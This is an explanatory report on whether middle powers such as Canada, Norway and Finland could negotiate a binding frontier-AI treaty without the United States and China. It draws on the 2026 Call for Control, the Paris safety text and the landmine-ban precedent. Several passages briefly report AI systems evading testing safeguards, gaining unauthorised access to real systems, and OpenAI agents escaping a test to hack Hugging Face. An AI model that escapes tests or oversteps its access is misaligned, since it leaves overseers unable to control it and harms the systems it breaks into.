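# Could middle powers draft an AI agreement without the United States and China?

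## What is a middle-power AI agreement, and whom could it bind?

A middle-power AI agreement is a proposed treaty on the most capable AI systems that states such as Canada, Japan, South Korea and Norway would write without waiting for the two AI superpowers, the United States and China. Its supporters want binding rules on how companies develop and test these systems, and some want to stop the most dangerous work. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a non-binding statement that Finland and Norway launched in September, is the closest governments have come to such a treaty so far.

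A middle power is a state with real diplomatic or economic weight that cannot set world rules alone. There is no agreed list. A Wall Street Journal report, republished by the Hindustan Times as *Squeezed by U.S. and China, the world's middle powers are teaming up*, names Canada, most of Europe, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Brazil and Turkey. Michael Emerson (2026), of the Brussels think tank CEPS, tries to be more exact in *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and why this has become a global necessity*. He starts with the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, and removes the United States. That leaves 38 countries by his count, with a little over a billion people by the figures in his table. Counting only countries of at least 20 million people cuts the group to 14 and excludes the Nordic states, despite the Nordic role in launching the September statement. Emerson also thinks the label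 fits Europe poorly, since the EU and its largest members could together be a major global power. Kirton (2026), in *Carney's Canada Is a Principal Power in a G7-Centred World*, disputes the label even for Canada.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and most of the other leading laboratories are American companies, and their closest rivals are Chinese. South Korea's science ministry counted 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

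A treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the activity it is meant to govern. How much that matters depends partly on what legal effect a treaty can have on a state that never joined it.

### Declarations and treaties

A political declaration records what governments would like to happen, while a treaty creates legal rights and duties between them. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* lists four tests for a treaty: the parties intend to create legal rights and duties, they are states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law governs the text, and the text is in writing. A text's title does not determine whether it is a treaty. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, but the Rio Declaration of 1992 is not.

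AI diplomacy has already produced both political and legally binding agreements. The United States and China both joined the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, a political text on the risks of frontier AI. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI followed in 2024. According to the Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, it was the first legally binding international instrument on AI, and its early signatories included Canada, Japan and Britain.

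The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the general rules for making treaties, and its history is a fair guide to the stages involved.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties began with a mandate, which is a decision to hold negotiations on a particular subject. The UN General Assembly gave that mandate in resolutions of December 1966 and December 1967. Diplomats then met in Vienna to draft the text at two sessions, in spring 1968 and spring 1969. In many negotiations, a core group of a few governments writes most of the text and recruits others to it.

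Adoption fixes a treaty's wording, and the voting rule can determine whether a text is adopted at all. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted on 22 May 1969, every state that took part in the drafting must normally agree to the text. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Some standing forums require consensus, which lets any single state block a text. Governments can avoid giving every state that veto by convening their own conference.

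States could sign from the following day. Signing usually doesn't commit a state to the treaty's full terms, but under Article 18 a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A government that signed a ban on very large training runs and then approved one a month later would have a weak legal defence, even though the ban did not yet bind it.

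A signatory later confirms its consent to the treaty by ratifying it. The gap between signing and ratifying gives governments time to seek approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that did not sign can join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification and usually happens after the treaty is in force.

A treaty starts to bind its parties when it enters into force. If its drafters set no conditions for this, it happens only once every negotiating state has consented to be bound, so most large treaties instead require a specified number of ratifications. Some also require ratification by particular kinds of state, which lets those states delay the treaty for everyone else. Once the treaty is in force, the parties must perform it in good faith, and under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties they cannot use their domestic law to justify failing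 to do so.

The Vienna Convention entered into force on 27 January 1980, a little over thirteen years after the first resolution. Its 1986 companion, on treaties with international organisations, was still not in force when the UN issued its guide in 1999. An AI treaty that took as long would enter into force long after the models it was written for had gone out of use. Its drafters would need to make the conditions for entry into force much easier to meet, or use Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, which lets states apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force.

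### States outside the treaty

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party without that state's consent. Under Article 35, an obligation arises only if the parties intend to create it and the outside state expressly accepts it in writing. Rights are easier to create, because Article 36 presumes that the outside state assents unless there is some sign that it doesn't. Once the state has accepted an obligation, Article 37 normally requires both its agreement and that of the parties to change it. *Article 34*, a chapter in a scholarly commentary on the Convention, traces the consent rule to the sovereignty and independence of states, but adds that the rule is not absolute.

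If Canada, Japan and the Nordic countries ratified a treaty banning the training of models above a certain size, it would not bind the United States or China. Either country could still let a company in California or Beijing, respectively, train such a model without breaching the treaty.

Article 38 leaves one other route open, which is custom. Rules of customary international law can bind states that never signed a treaty. Under the *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), from the UN's International Law Commission, which works on codifying international law, such a rule requires a general practice that states follow out of a sense of legal right or obligation, rather than habit. A treaty can write down an existing custom, firm up an emerging one, or start a practice that later becomes one. There is hardly any settled state practice on training AI models,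 so a middle-power treaty would probably have to start one, which is the slowest of the three.

The Commission sets no minimum time for a customary rule to form, but the practice has to be widespread, representative and consistent, which normally takes years. UN resolutions don't remove this requirement. The Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* rejects the idea of "instant custom" and treats negative votes and abstentions as possible evidence that states have not accepted a rule.

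The first of two further difficulties for frontier AI is deciding whose practice counts. Just Security's *The 2018 Annual Report of the U.N. International Law Commission* quotes the Commission calling the participation of "specially affected States" an indispensable factor. The United States and China, where companies build frontier AI, are probably the states that a rule on it would affect most.

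The other difficulty is that a state can opt out while a custom is forming. A persistent objector escapes the rule for as long as it keeps objecting, provided that it began before the rule formed, states its objection clearly to other states, and repeats it when circumstances require. The Commission's example is the territorial sea, where some governments resisted the emerging twelve-mile limit because they preferred three, four or six miles. If enough states object beforehand, no rule forms. Donald Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which relays a Wall Street Journal account. The speech is probably too general to count as a legal objection to a particular rule, but it suggests that a proper objection would take little effort. Custom is therefore unlikely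 to bind either superpower against its will.

A treaty can still affect states that it does not bind, in four ways:

- **Stigma:** a ban can attach a reputational cost to a practice, and that cost may reach governments and companies in states that never joined.
- **Jurisdiction over territory:** a treaty normally covers each party's entire territory under Article 29, so a member that is the host state of a data centre can apply the rules there even when the owner is American or Chinese.
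- **Conditions on trade:** members can refuse to let a product into their markets unless it meets their requirements, as Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose for safety testing and independent audits in a commentary summarised by PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).
- **Later accession:** the text can leave room for the superpowers to join afterwards, on terms that other states have already written.

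### Why the idea gained ground in 2026

On 20 January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Switzerland. Trump had repeatedly talked of making Canada the 51st American state, as DW noted in its report on the speech. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) said the world was going through "a rupture, not a transition" and argued that great powers had begun to use trade, finance and supply chains as weapons. He said that a middle power negotiating alone with a much stronger state does so from weakness, and that middle powers that do this one at a time end up competing to be the most accommodating. "If we're not at the table, we're on the menu," he said. He proposed what he called variable geometry, meaning different coalitions for different issues, each made up of states with enough in common to act together.

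He spent only one sentence on AI cooperation, saying that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies. In a speech to the Australian Parliament on 5 March, according to Emerson, he named digital policy and AI as one of five subjects for such coalitions.

In June, middle powers saw how they could lose access to AI models they depend on. According to Brookings, an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls.

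This argument about power does not by itself give a reason to slow AI down, since a government that fears depending on American models might well decide to build its own. The case for restraint came from worry about the AI systems themselves. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that he and the Finnish president were responding to concerns from people inside the AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). In their statement, they also cited recent cases in which AI systems had got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

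Middle powers often want different things, but Carney's remedy also assumes that their aims are similar. In the Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, Cornell University economist Eswar Prasad warned that middle powers could add to the instability unless they look beyond their short-term interests. The report itself cited India, which refused to join sanctions on Russian oil sales after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. An AI coalition would have to hold together countries that disagree on many other issues.

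### Building AI together and restraining it together

People use "middle-power cooperation on AI" to mean either joint development, in which countries pool money, compute and researchers to build AI, or joint restraint, in which they agree on rules that limit what anyone may build or how they may build it.

Much of the writing on middle powers is about developing AI, and none of the three plans described here would forbid anyone to train a model. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose that "AI bridge powers" train frontier models together, along the lines of CERN (the European physics laboratory) or Airbus. They concede that the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's AI compute, but point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the two superpowers. Brookings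 argues that no coalition could match the spending of five American companies, which may exceed $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. It recommends concentrating on industrial AI and robotics in sectors where security matters more than price. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, proposes that small groups of states combine their positions in the supply chain to gain bargaining power.

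Restraint proposals aim to prevent the development of dangerous AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly all fields. The United States and China would lead the coalition. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* has a similar goal, but middle powers would sign a binding agreement first, restrict trade in AI with non-members, and raise the penalties until the superpowers found it better to join. Comparisons with the landmine ban and the nuclear-ban treaty apply to restraint proposals because states wrote both prohibitions without the leading military powers.

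The two projects overlap in places. Governments that share laboratories for testing models, for example, are pooling resources to enforce rules. A jointly built frontier model is harder to reconcile with restraint, because the treaty would bind its members from the day it entered into force. The laboratory building the model would have to obey limits that its American and Chinese competitors could ignore.

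## Which states are working together on frontier AI, and what have they agreed?

By mid-November 2026, governments had published two joint texts on frontier AI that neither the United States nor China had signed. Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control on 21 September. France followed on 9 November with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which companies also signed. Neither text is legally binding. Norway, Finland, Canada, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed both, so any core group for a treaty would probably include some of them.

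### The Call for Control

Norway and Finland put the Call together quickly. Støre said Carney replied to his message within ten minutes to say Canada would join. According to reporter.gr, Carney was discussing AI regulation with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, at about the same time, and France was asking the UN Security Council to focus on AI and security. The statement is two pages long and contains three requests.

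It asks companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution. In the text published by the President of Finland, this institution would be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

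These are modest requests. The call for "mandatory" testing is non-binding, so companies can ignore it unless a government makes testing compulsory. As the Hindustan Times noted, the statement creates no agency and doesn't specify the capability thresholds. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, it doesn't openly suggest slowing AI down either. A duty to test models before release also would not have prevented an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and software.

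The proposed institution is the part of the Call most likely to lead to a treaty. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, Anews reported. An AI agency with similar inspection powers would almost certainly need a treaty, because inspectors cannot enter a country's data centres without its consent. The Call does not specify such powers. The phrase "enable verification" leaves open who would inspect what, and the ability to "convene states" would not let the institution stop a dangerous training run.

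Stubb and Støre have deliberately left the form of the institution open. Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, but he did not want people to reject the idea merely because of the UN connection. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency would take up the subject, since he finds both groups more focused than the UN. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports both remarks. Either superpower could block a G20 text, because both are members and the group normally works by consensus. The United States also sits in the G7, which normally works by consensus too.

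### Who signed it, and who did not

The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) reports 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission.

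In his Davos speech, Carney talked about working with like-minded democracies. This list is much wider, since it includes Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. The request to share expertise across all regions may have helped attract countries that build no frontier models and mainly worry about being left behind. That breadth gives the Call more weight at the UN, but it could also make agreement harder on who should see confidential information about a company's models.

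Several obvious candidates did not sign at the launch, including Japan, South Korea, France, Britain, Italy, Poland, Sweden, India and Brazil. Of the seven countries named individually in the Wall Street Journal report on middle powers, only Canada, Australia and Turkey signed. Singapore was the only signatory from East or South-East Asia, where much of the world's chip industry is based.

Nine more countries signed soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*, which does not name them. It is unclear whether they include Japan, South Korea, France or Britain. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has also backed the Call. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes him repeating the Call's wording on an institution almost exactly.

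### The leaders' meeting of 28 October

Støre and Stubb held an online meeting five weeks after the launch to discuss next steps. Leaders from 31 countries took part, and the two hosts issued a joint statement at the end, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026), which cites the Norwegian government's website.

Thematic groups are to do some of the follow-up work. Romania's foreign minister, Dan Neculăescu, offered to contribute his country's experience to them and to help develop common standards. He was particularly concerned about cyberattacks, disinformation and military uses of AI. The Call mentions neither disinformation nor military uses, and a group that takes on both will have less time to address the training and testing of frontier models. It would also have to deal with subjects on which governments already disagree for other reasons.

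Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a more specific proposal. He suggested that interested countries start a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, and develop and test secure ways to share the information before moving to a wider framework. He took the idea from international aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. Governments, businesses and other organisations that use frontier models would report serious failures and near misses, even if nobody came to harm.

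A pilot like this has advantages for a coalition without the United States and China because it needs no treaty, a handful of countries can begin it, and hospitals or banks in those countries will see some failures that the developer never hears about. But the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 mostly took place inside American companies, during tests that outsiders could not observe. Members would learn about another such incident only if the company chose to tell them or an American rule required it to. Neither Singapore's account of the meeting nor Romania's mentions work on a treaty.

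### The Paris text

Macron's meeting on 9 November had about 50 participants, many of them on video. The French presidency listed leaders from Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, and representatives of the UN and the OECD. Executives from seven companies also attended, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral AI, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The United States sent its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. No EU officials took part, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, even though the EU writes the AI rules for most of the European countries that did.

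Fewer governments signed than attended, while more companies signed than attended. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) relays a list from the Canadian prime minister's office:

- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
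- **Civil-society bodies:** LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that Google and Meta did not sign. No Chinese company is on the list.

The signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic matter more than those of most governments because the two companies build some of the models the text covers. Under the text, developers of advanced models agree to publish their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to let qualified independent experts evaluate the systems. They also agree to set up ways to shut the systems down and to strengthen their internal oversight.

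Governments, developers and researchers commit to a common framework for evaluating and managing risks. It would use the existing International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that work on testing methods. The evaluations would focus on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and on loss of human control over AI systems. Signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository, so that outsiders could compare different companies' models.

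The governments plan to open confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation, and they promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. All the signatories agreed to improve early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents. They will also study whether to create a specific mechanism for international cooperation, a commitment about as tentative as the Call's wording on an institution.

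On paper this goes further than the Call, since it covers liability and whistleblowers and the companies themselves signed it. It has no means of enforcement, though. The French communiqué gives no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that he had nothing against the contents, but that the commitments would never work without regulators to follow up on them. Shared testing formats and a public repository could be useful even without enforcement, and a later treaty could adopt them, but a company that finds a commitment expensive can still drop it without breaking any law.

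Global News names Japan among the first endorsers, but A Haber, BetaKit and Al Bayan leave it out, and A Haber's list comes from a signatory government. Japan therefore very probably attended without signing, as Britain and Sierra Leone did. After the meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for closer exchanges between countries on assessing risks and cited the expertise of Japan's AI safety institute. She added that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

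This gap between attending and signing had already appeared at a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, where only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the political declaration. At the Paris meeting, six of the nine governments represented by their leaders signed, including France, but Macron had chosen whom to invite. The proportion signing would probably fall if governments were asked to accept legal duties.

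### Where each government stands

The signatures give a rough order of commitment among the main candidates:

| State | First signatory of the Call | Paris text |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, Finland | Yes, as initiators | Signed |
| Canada, Netherlands, Bahrain | Yes | Signed |
| Australia, Denmark, Iceland, Germany, Singapore | Yes | Not a signatory |
| France | No | Signed, as convener |
| Japan, Britain | No | Attended, very probably without signing |
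| South Korea, Sweden | No | Not a signatory |

Norway and Finland have done the most to bring in other governments. Among the other Nordic countries, Denmark and Iceland signed at the launch but Sweden did not.

Canada has been the most vocal of the larger candidates. Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body that would help set rules and limits for AI, and on 20 September he urged the United States, China and France to join Canada in regulating it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, was more cautious three days later. When journalists asked whether Canada was leading the international effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation and a $150 million investment in Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's research on safer AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of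 AI* (Karadeglija, 2026).

Canada is also paying to develop AI. Before the federal budget in early November, Carney announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, the Canadian developer that signed the Paris text. Cohere can meet a commitment to publish risks and accept outside testing without giving up its business. A treaty capping the size of training runs could be much harder on it, and the government would then be limiting a company it had just invested in.

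Australia has concentrated on technical work. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Canada to exchange information on AI risks and evaluations, do joint research and support common guidelines. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources said that the countries would cooperate through their AI safety institutes, and that Australia would set up its own institute in the first half of 2026. A shared ability to test models would be useful under any treaty, but the memorandum does not limit what companies may build.

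Japan seems to want a similar kind of cooperation. Takaichi's remark about different approaches to monitoring would fit better with a system in which governments compare test results and each decides how to respond than with a single inspectorate applying the same rules everywhere. She may only have been defending Japan's freedom to regulate in its own way at home, and the remark doesn't show that Japan would refuse to negotiate.

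South Korea has shown the least public commitment of the states that supporters usually name. It was not among the Call's first signatories, and the French presidency did not list it among the countries whose leaders took part in Paris. But it hosted the second global AI summit in 2024, so it has some interest in the subject. It came third in its own science ministry's count of notable models, far behind the United States and China. It might therefore lose more from limits on training than Norway or Finland would.

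Neither France nor Britain joined the Call at its launch, but France convened the Paris meeting and signed the resulting text. Britain was not among the text's first signatories, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part in the meeting and offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. The British government seems to prefer international standards, and it stresses what AI could do for cancer and dementia treatment as much as the risks.

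### Has anyone proposed a treaty?

By mid-November 2026, none of these governments had publicly proposed a binding text, sought a mandate to negotiate one, or offered to convene a negotiating conference. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties began with a mandate, a stage the Call has not yet reached. Carney's technology stability body comes closest, but he has not said publicly whether it would be based on a treaty or who could join.

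The most treaty-like suggestion came from a company. In a proposal to the UN Security Council, Amodei called for an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons and for evaluation systems to track AI progress worldwide, according to reporter.gr. Such a ban would restrict one use of AI and could leave companies free to train models of any size.

The governments leading the effort plan to include the superpowers. The Call addresses all UN members, and Stubb told Politico that guardrails would be in the interest of both the United States and China. Carney's appeal of 20 September named both countries. Washington's answer so far has been discouraging. Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, told the UN in September that the speed of AI progress was no reason to constrain it with new global governance structures. Many of the governments that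 want such structures also rely on American protection, which makes an open break with Washington risky.

The Call may be a first step toward a treaty. It went from 20 countries to 29 in about five weeks, which is fast by diplomatic standards, and governments often agree on a political statement before they negotiate a treaty. But no step so far has required a government to change its laws or seriously annoy an ally. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch thinks a treaty would take too long and wants governments to enforce existing laws instead. The first clear evidence of progress toward a treaty would be a government offering to host negotiations or circulating a draft.

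Middle powers could discuss an agreement at two meetings in 2027. Britain holds the G20 presidency that year, and Burnham intends to make AI a main topic. The next AI summit in the series that began at Bletchley is due in Geneva in June. A government that wanted a formal UN mandate would need to go to the General Assembly, where neither the United States nor China has a veto.

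## How was the landmine ban negotiated without the United States, Russia and China?

Canada offered to host negotiations on a landmine treaty in October 1996. Less than two and a half years later, a treaty was in force that banned anti-personnel mines, the kind that a person sets off. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it. As of mid-November 2026, no government had offered to host negotiations on an AI treaty.

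### From Geneva to Oslo

A protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) already set some rules on landmines. Governments finished revising it in Geneva on 3 May 1996, but they worked under a consensus rule and could not agree on a ban. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, report that more than 40 states already supported a total ban and that the result caused widespread dismay. Both men worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and took part in the negotiations that followed.

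Canada invited pro-ban states to a conference in Ottawa that October. Fifty governments came as full participants, including the United States, and another 24 observed, including Russia and South Korea. In his closing speech, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by asking all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. *The Ottawa Process*, a study of the lessons for campaigners, records much criticism of the deadline, even though the delegates' governments said they favoured a ban. Many people still thought the revised CCW protocol was the strictest agreement available.

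A core group of countries formed over the following months. Mines Action Canada's *Canada made history* lists Canada, Austria, Belgium, Mexico, Norway and South Africa, and Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, adds the Philippines and Colombia. The ICRC and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of campaign groups, worked closely with the core group.

Austria circulated a first draft within weeks of Axworthy's speech. In December 1996, the UN General Assembly urged states to conclude a ban as soon as possible, with more than 150 votes in favour, none against and ten abstentions. The resolution gave the project the UN's backing without moving the drafting to a consensus forum. The core group then took the text through a quick series of meetings:

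| Date | Place | States present | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1996 | Ottawa | 50, plus 24 observers | Axworthy sets the deadline |
| February 1997 | Vienna | 111 | States comment on Austria's first draft |
| April 1997 | Bonn | 121 | States discuss verification |
| June 1997 | Brussels | More than 150 | 97 states endorse a total ban |
| September 1997 | Oslo | 90, plus 32 observers | The conference adopts the treaty |
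| December 1997 | Ottawa | Not comparable | 122 states sign |

Successive drafts became stricter about what was banned and more lenient about deadlines. The CCW protocol defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person's presence or contact. The ICRC feared that governments would claim some other primary purpose for their mines, and Austria deleted "primarily" from its second draft. The first draft gave states one year to destroy their stocks and five years to clear mined land. The final treaty gives them four years to destroy stocks and ten to clear land, and heavily mined countries can ask to extend the clearance deadline.

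The ban's supporters disagreed about verification. Germany wanted something close to arms-control inspections, while Mexico opposed verification, partly because it thought checks would be impractical. Mines can be made without a large factory, hidden easily and smuggled across borders. The ICRC urged governments not to let the question hold up the ban, since states had mostly respected earlier weapons bans that had no verification. Under the compromise, each member reports on itself every year. If others doubt a report, they can vote to send a fact-finding mission, which the member must admit.

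Only states that supported the Brussels conference's declaration could take part fully in the Oslo negotiations and vote on the final text. The declaration endorsed a comprehensive ban and Axworthy's deadline, so governments had to accept the aim of a ban before they could help decide the treaty's wording.

### What the United States wanted

Norway opened the Oslo conference on 1 September 1997 and scheduled it for three weeks. If the participants could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide an issue. According to Velin, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, who chaired the conference, never called a vote. He judged which position had majority support and moved on.

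President Bill Clinton launched his own effort to ban anti-personnel mines in May 1996, according to the White House's *Banning Anti-Personnel Landmines* (1997). But the United States joined the Ottawa Process only on 18 August 1997, two weeks before the Oslo conference. Leklem reported at the time, in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*, that the United States would ask for several changes to the treaty, including an exception for Korea.

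American negotiators proposed an exemption for countries serving in a United Nations command that had concluded an armistice, wording meant to cover Korea. They wanted to keep weapons that scatter anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together from the air. They also asked for nine years to phase out anti-personnel mines and the right to leave the treaty if attacked. Finally, they proposed letting members keep foreign-owned mines on their territory. The other delegations refused, so a member must destroy any stocks under its jurisdiction or control, whoever owns them.

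The United States had serious reasons for its requests. Clinton regarded the mines between the two Koreas as a key part of the defence against a North Korean army of 1.5 million, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Will Not Sign Land Mine Ban* (1997). South Korea agreed, and one of its officials called the mines a powerful deterrent that could greatly reduce casualties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire*. Clinton also complained, in a statement published by the White House (1997), that the treaty would ban American anti-tank systems but explicitly permit those of other countries. His complaint had some basis, because the treaty allows anti-vehicle mines with devices that explode when someone tampers with them, but not ordinary anti-personnel mines used for the same purpose. One negotiator told Velin that relabelling those mines as protective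 devices did not change what they were.

Most delegations, especially those from heavily mined countries, wanted a ban with no exceptions. Australia, Germany and Spain would have accepted some of the American requests. But African states made up about a third of the participants and stayed united, so a concession to Washington could not win two-thirds support. The voting rule prevented the United States from blocking the treaty and made it very hard for the United States to weaken the text.

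Delegates also doubted that a concession would achieve much. Many told Velin that Russia and China would not sign a clear ban anyway, so a weaker text would bring in only the United States. Other governments would have wanted exceptions too. According to Maslen and Herby, when one state proposed letting members use mines in exceptional circumstances, the rest rejected the idea because they thought it would undermine the whole treaty.

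Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, called Clinton late one night to discuss dropping every American demand except a long delay. Campaigners and the governments most committed to a ban denounced the idea. Clinton announced on 17 September that the United States would not sign, and 89 countries adopted the treaty in Oslo.

In December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*. Velin lists 12 NATO members that already intended to sign when the United States pulled out. Canada later declared that its soldiers would not breach the treaty's ban on assisting others if they served in UN operations alongside a non-party that used mines. This made it easier to remain both a member of the treaty and an American ally. The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999, after 40 states had ratified it.

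Some doubted that speed and clarity were worth losing the major military powers. In Brussels, Australia had suggested that the treaty might become a "permanent partial solution". A senior official told Velin that the treaty's definitions and loose verification had cut it off from Russia, China and India.

### What the ban has achieved

The treaty had 166 parties in December 2025, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's research project. Five states then withdrew and Lebanon joined, which left 162 parties by November 2026.

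The treaty's clearest result is probably the destruction of existing mines. According to the United Nations, countries have destroyed more than 55 million landmines since the late 1990s, and over 30 countries have become mine-free. Other factors contributed, but the treaty gave members a deadline for destroying their stocks and a right to ask for help with clearance.

Casualties have probably fallen a long way too. Time's *No clean sweep for mines* reported in 1997 that landmines killed or maimed 25,000 civilians a year. The Landmine Monitor's 2026 report recorded at least 6,929 casualties in 2025. These figures can't give an exact decline, because the first was a rough estimate and the second counts recorded cases, including those caused by other explosives left over from war.

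Landmine casualties rose by 10 per cent in 2025 to their highest level since 2020, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Myanmar had 1,891 casualties and Syria 1,602, figures that the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) also gives. Together they accounted for half the world total, and neither country belongs to the treaty. Afghanistan had the most casualties of any member, with almost 500. This pattern suggests that membership helps, but civil wars would have made Myanmar and Syria dangerous anyway.

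Production has shrunk less than the membership figures might suggest. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) listed 12 states that still developed, produced or acquired anti-personnel mines, all outside the treaty, including China, India, Russia and Singapore. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports 15 actual or potential producers. Trade is hard to measure because mines are easy to smuggle. Members may transfer mines only for destruction or training, but in late 2024 the United States, a non-member, openly agreed to send some to Ukraine.

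### How American policy changed

The United States is a useful test of whether stigma can restrain a country outside the treaty. Clinton refused to sign, but he ordered the Pentagon to find a substitute for anti-personnel mines by 2006. In 2014, the Obama administration disclosed that American forces had used only one such munition since 1991, in Afghanistan in 2002, according to Just Security. Obama then restricted the use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula.

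Trump lifted that restriction in 2020, arguing that it could put American forces at a severe disadvantage, according to HSToday's *Trump Administration Loosens Obama-Era Restrictions on Land Mine Use*. Joe Biden restored it in June 2022. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy* says his administration also ruled out exports and promised to destroy any stocks not needed to defend South Korea. The United States then had about three million anti-personnel mines, according to Straight Arrow News' *White House announces US military land mine ban with Korea exception*.

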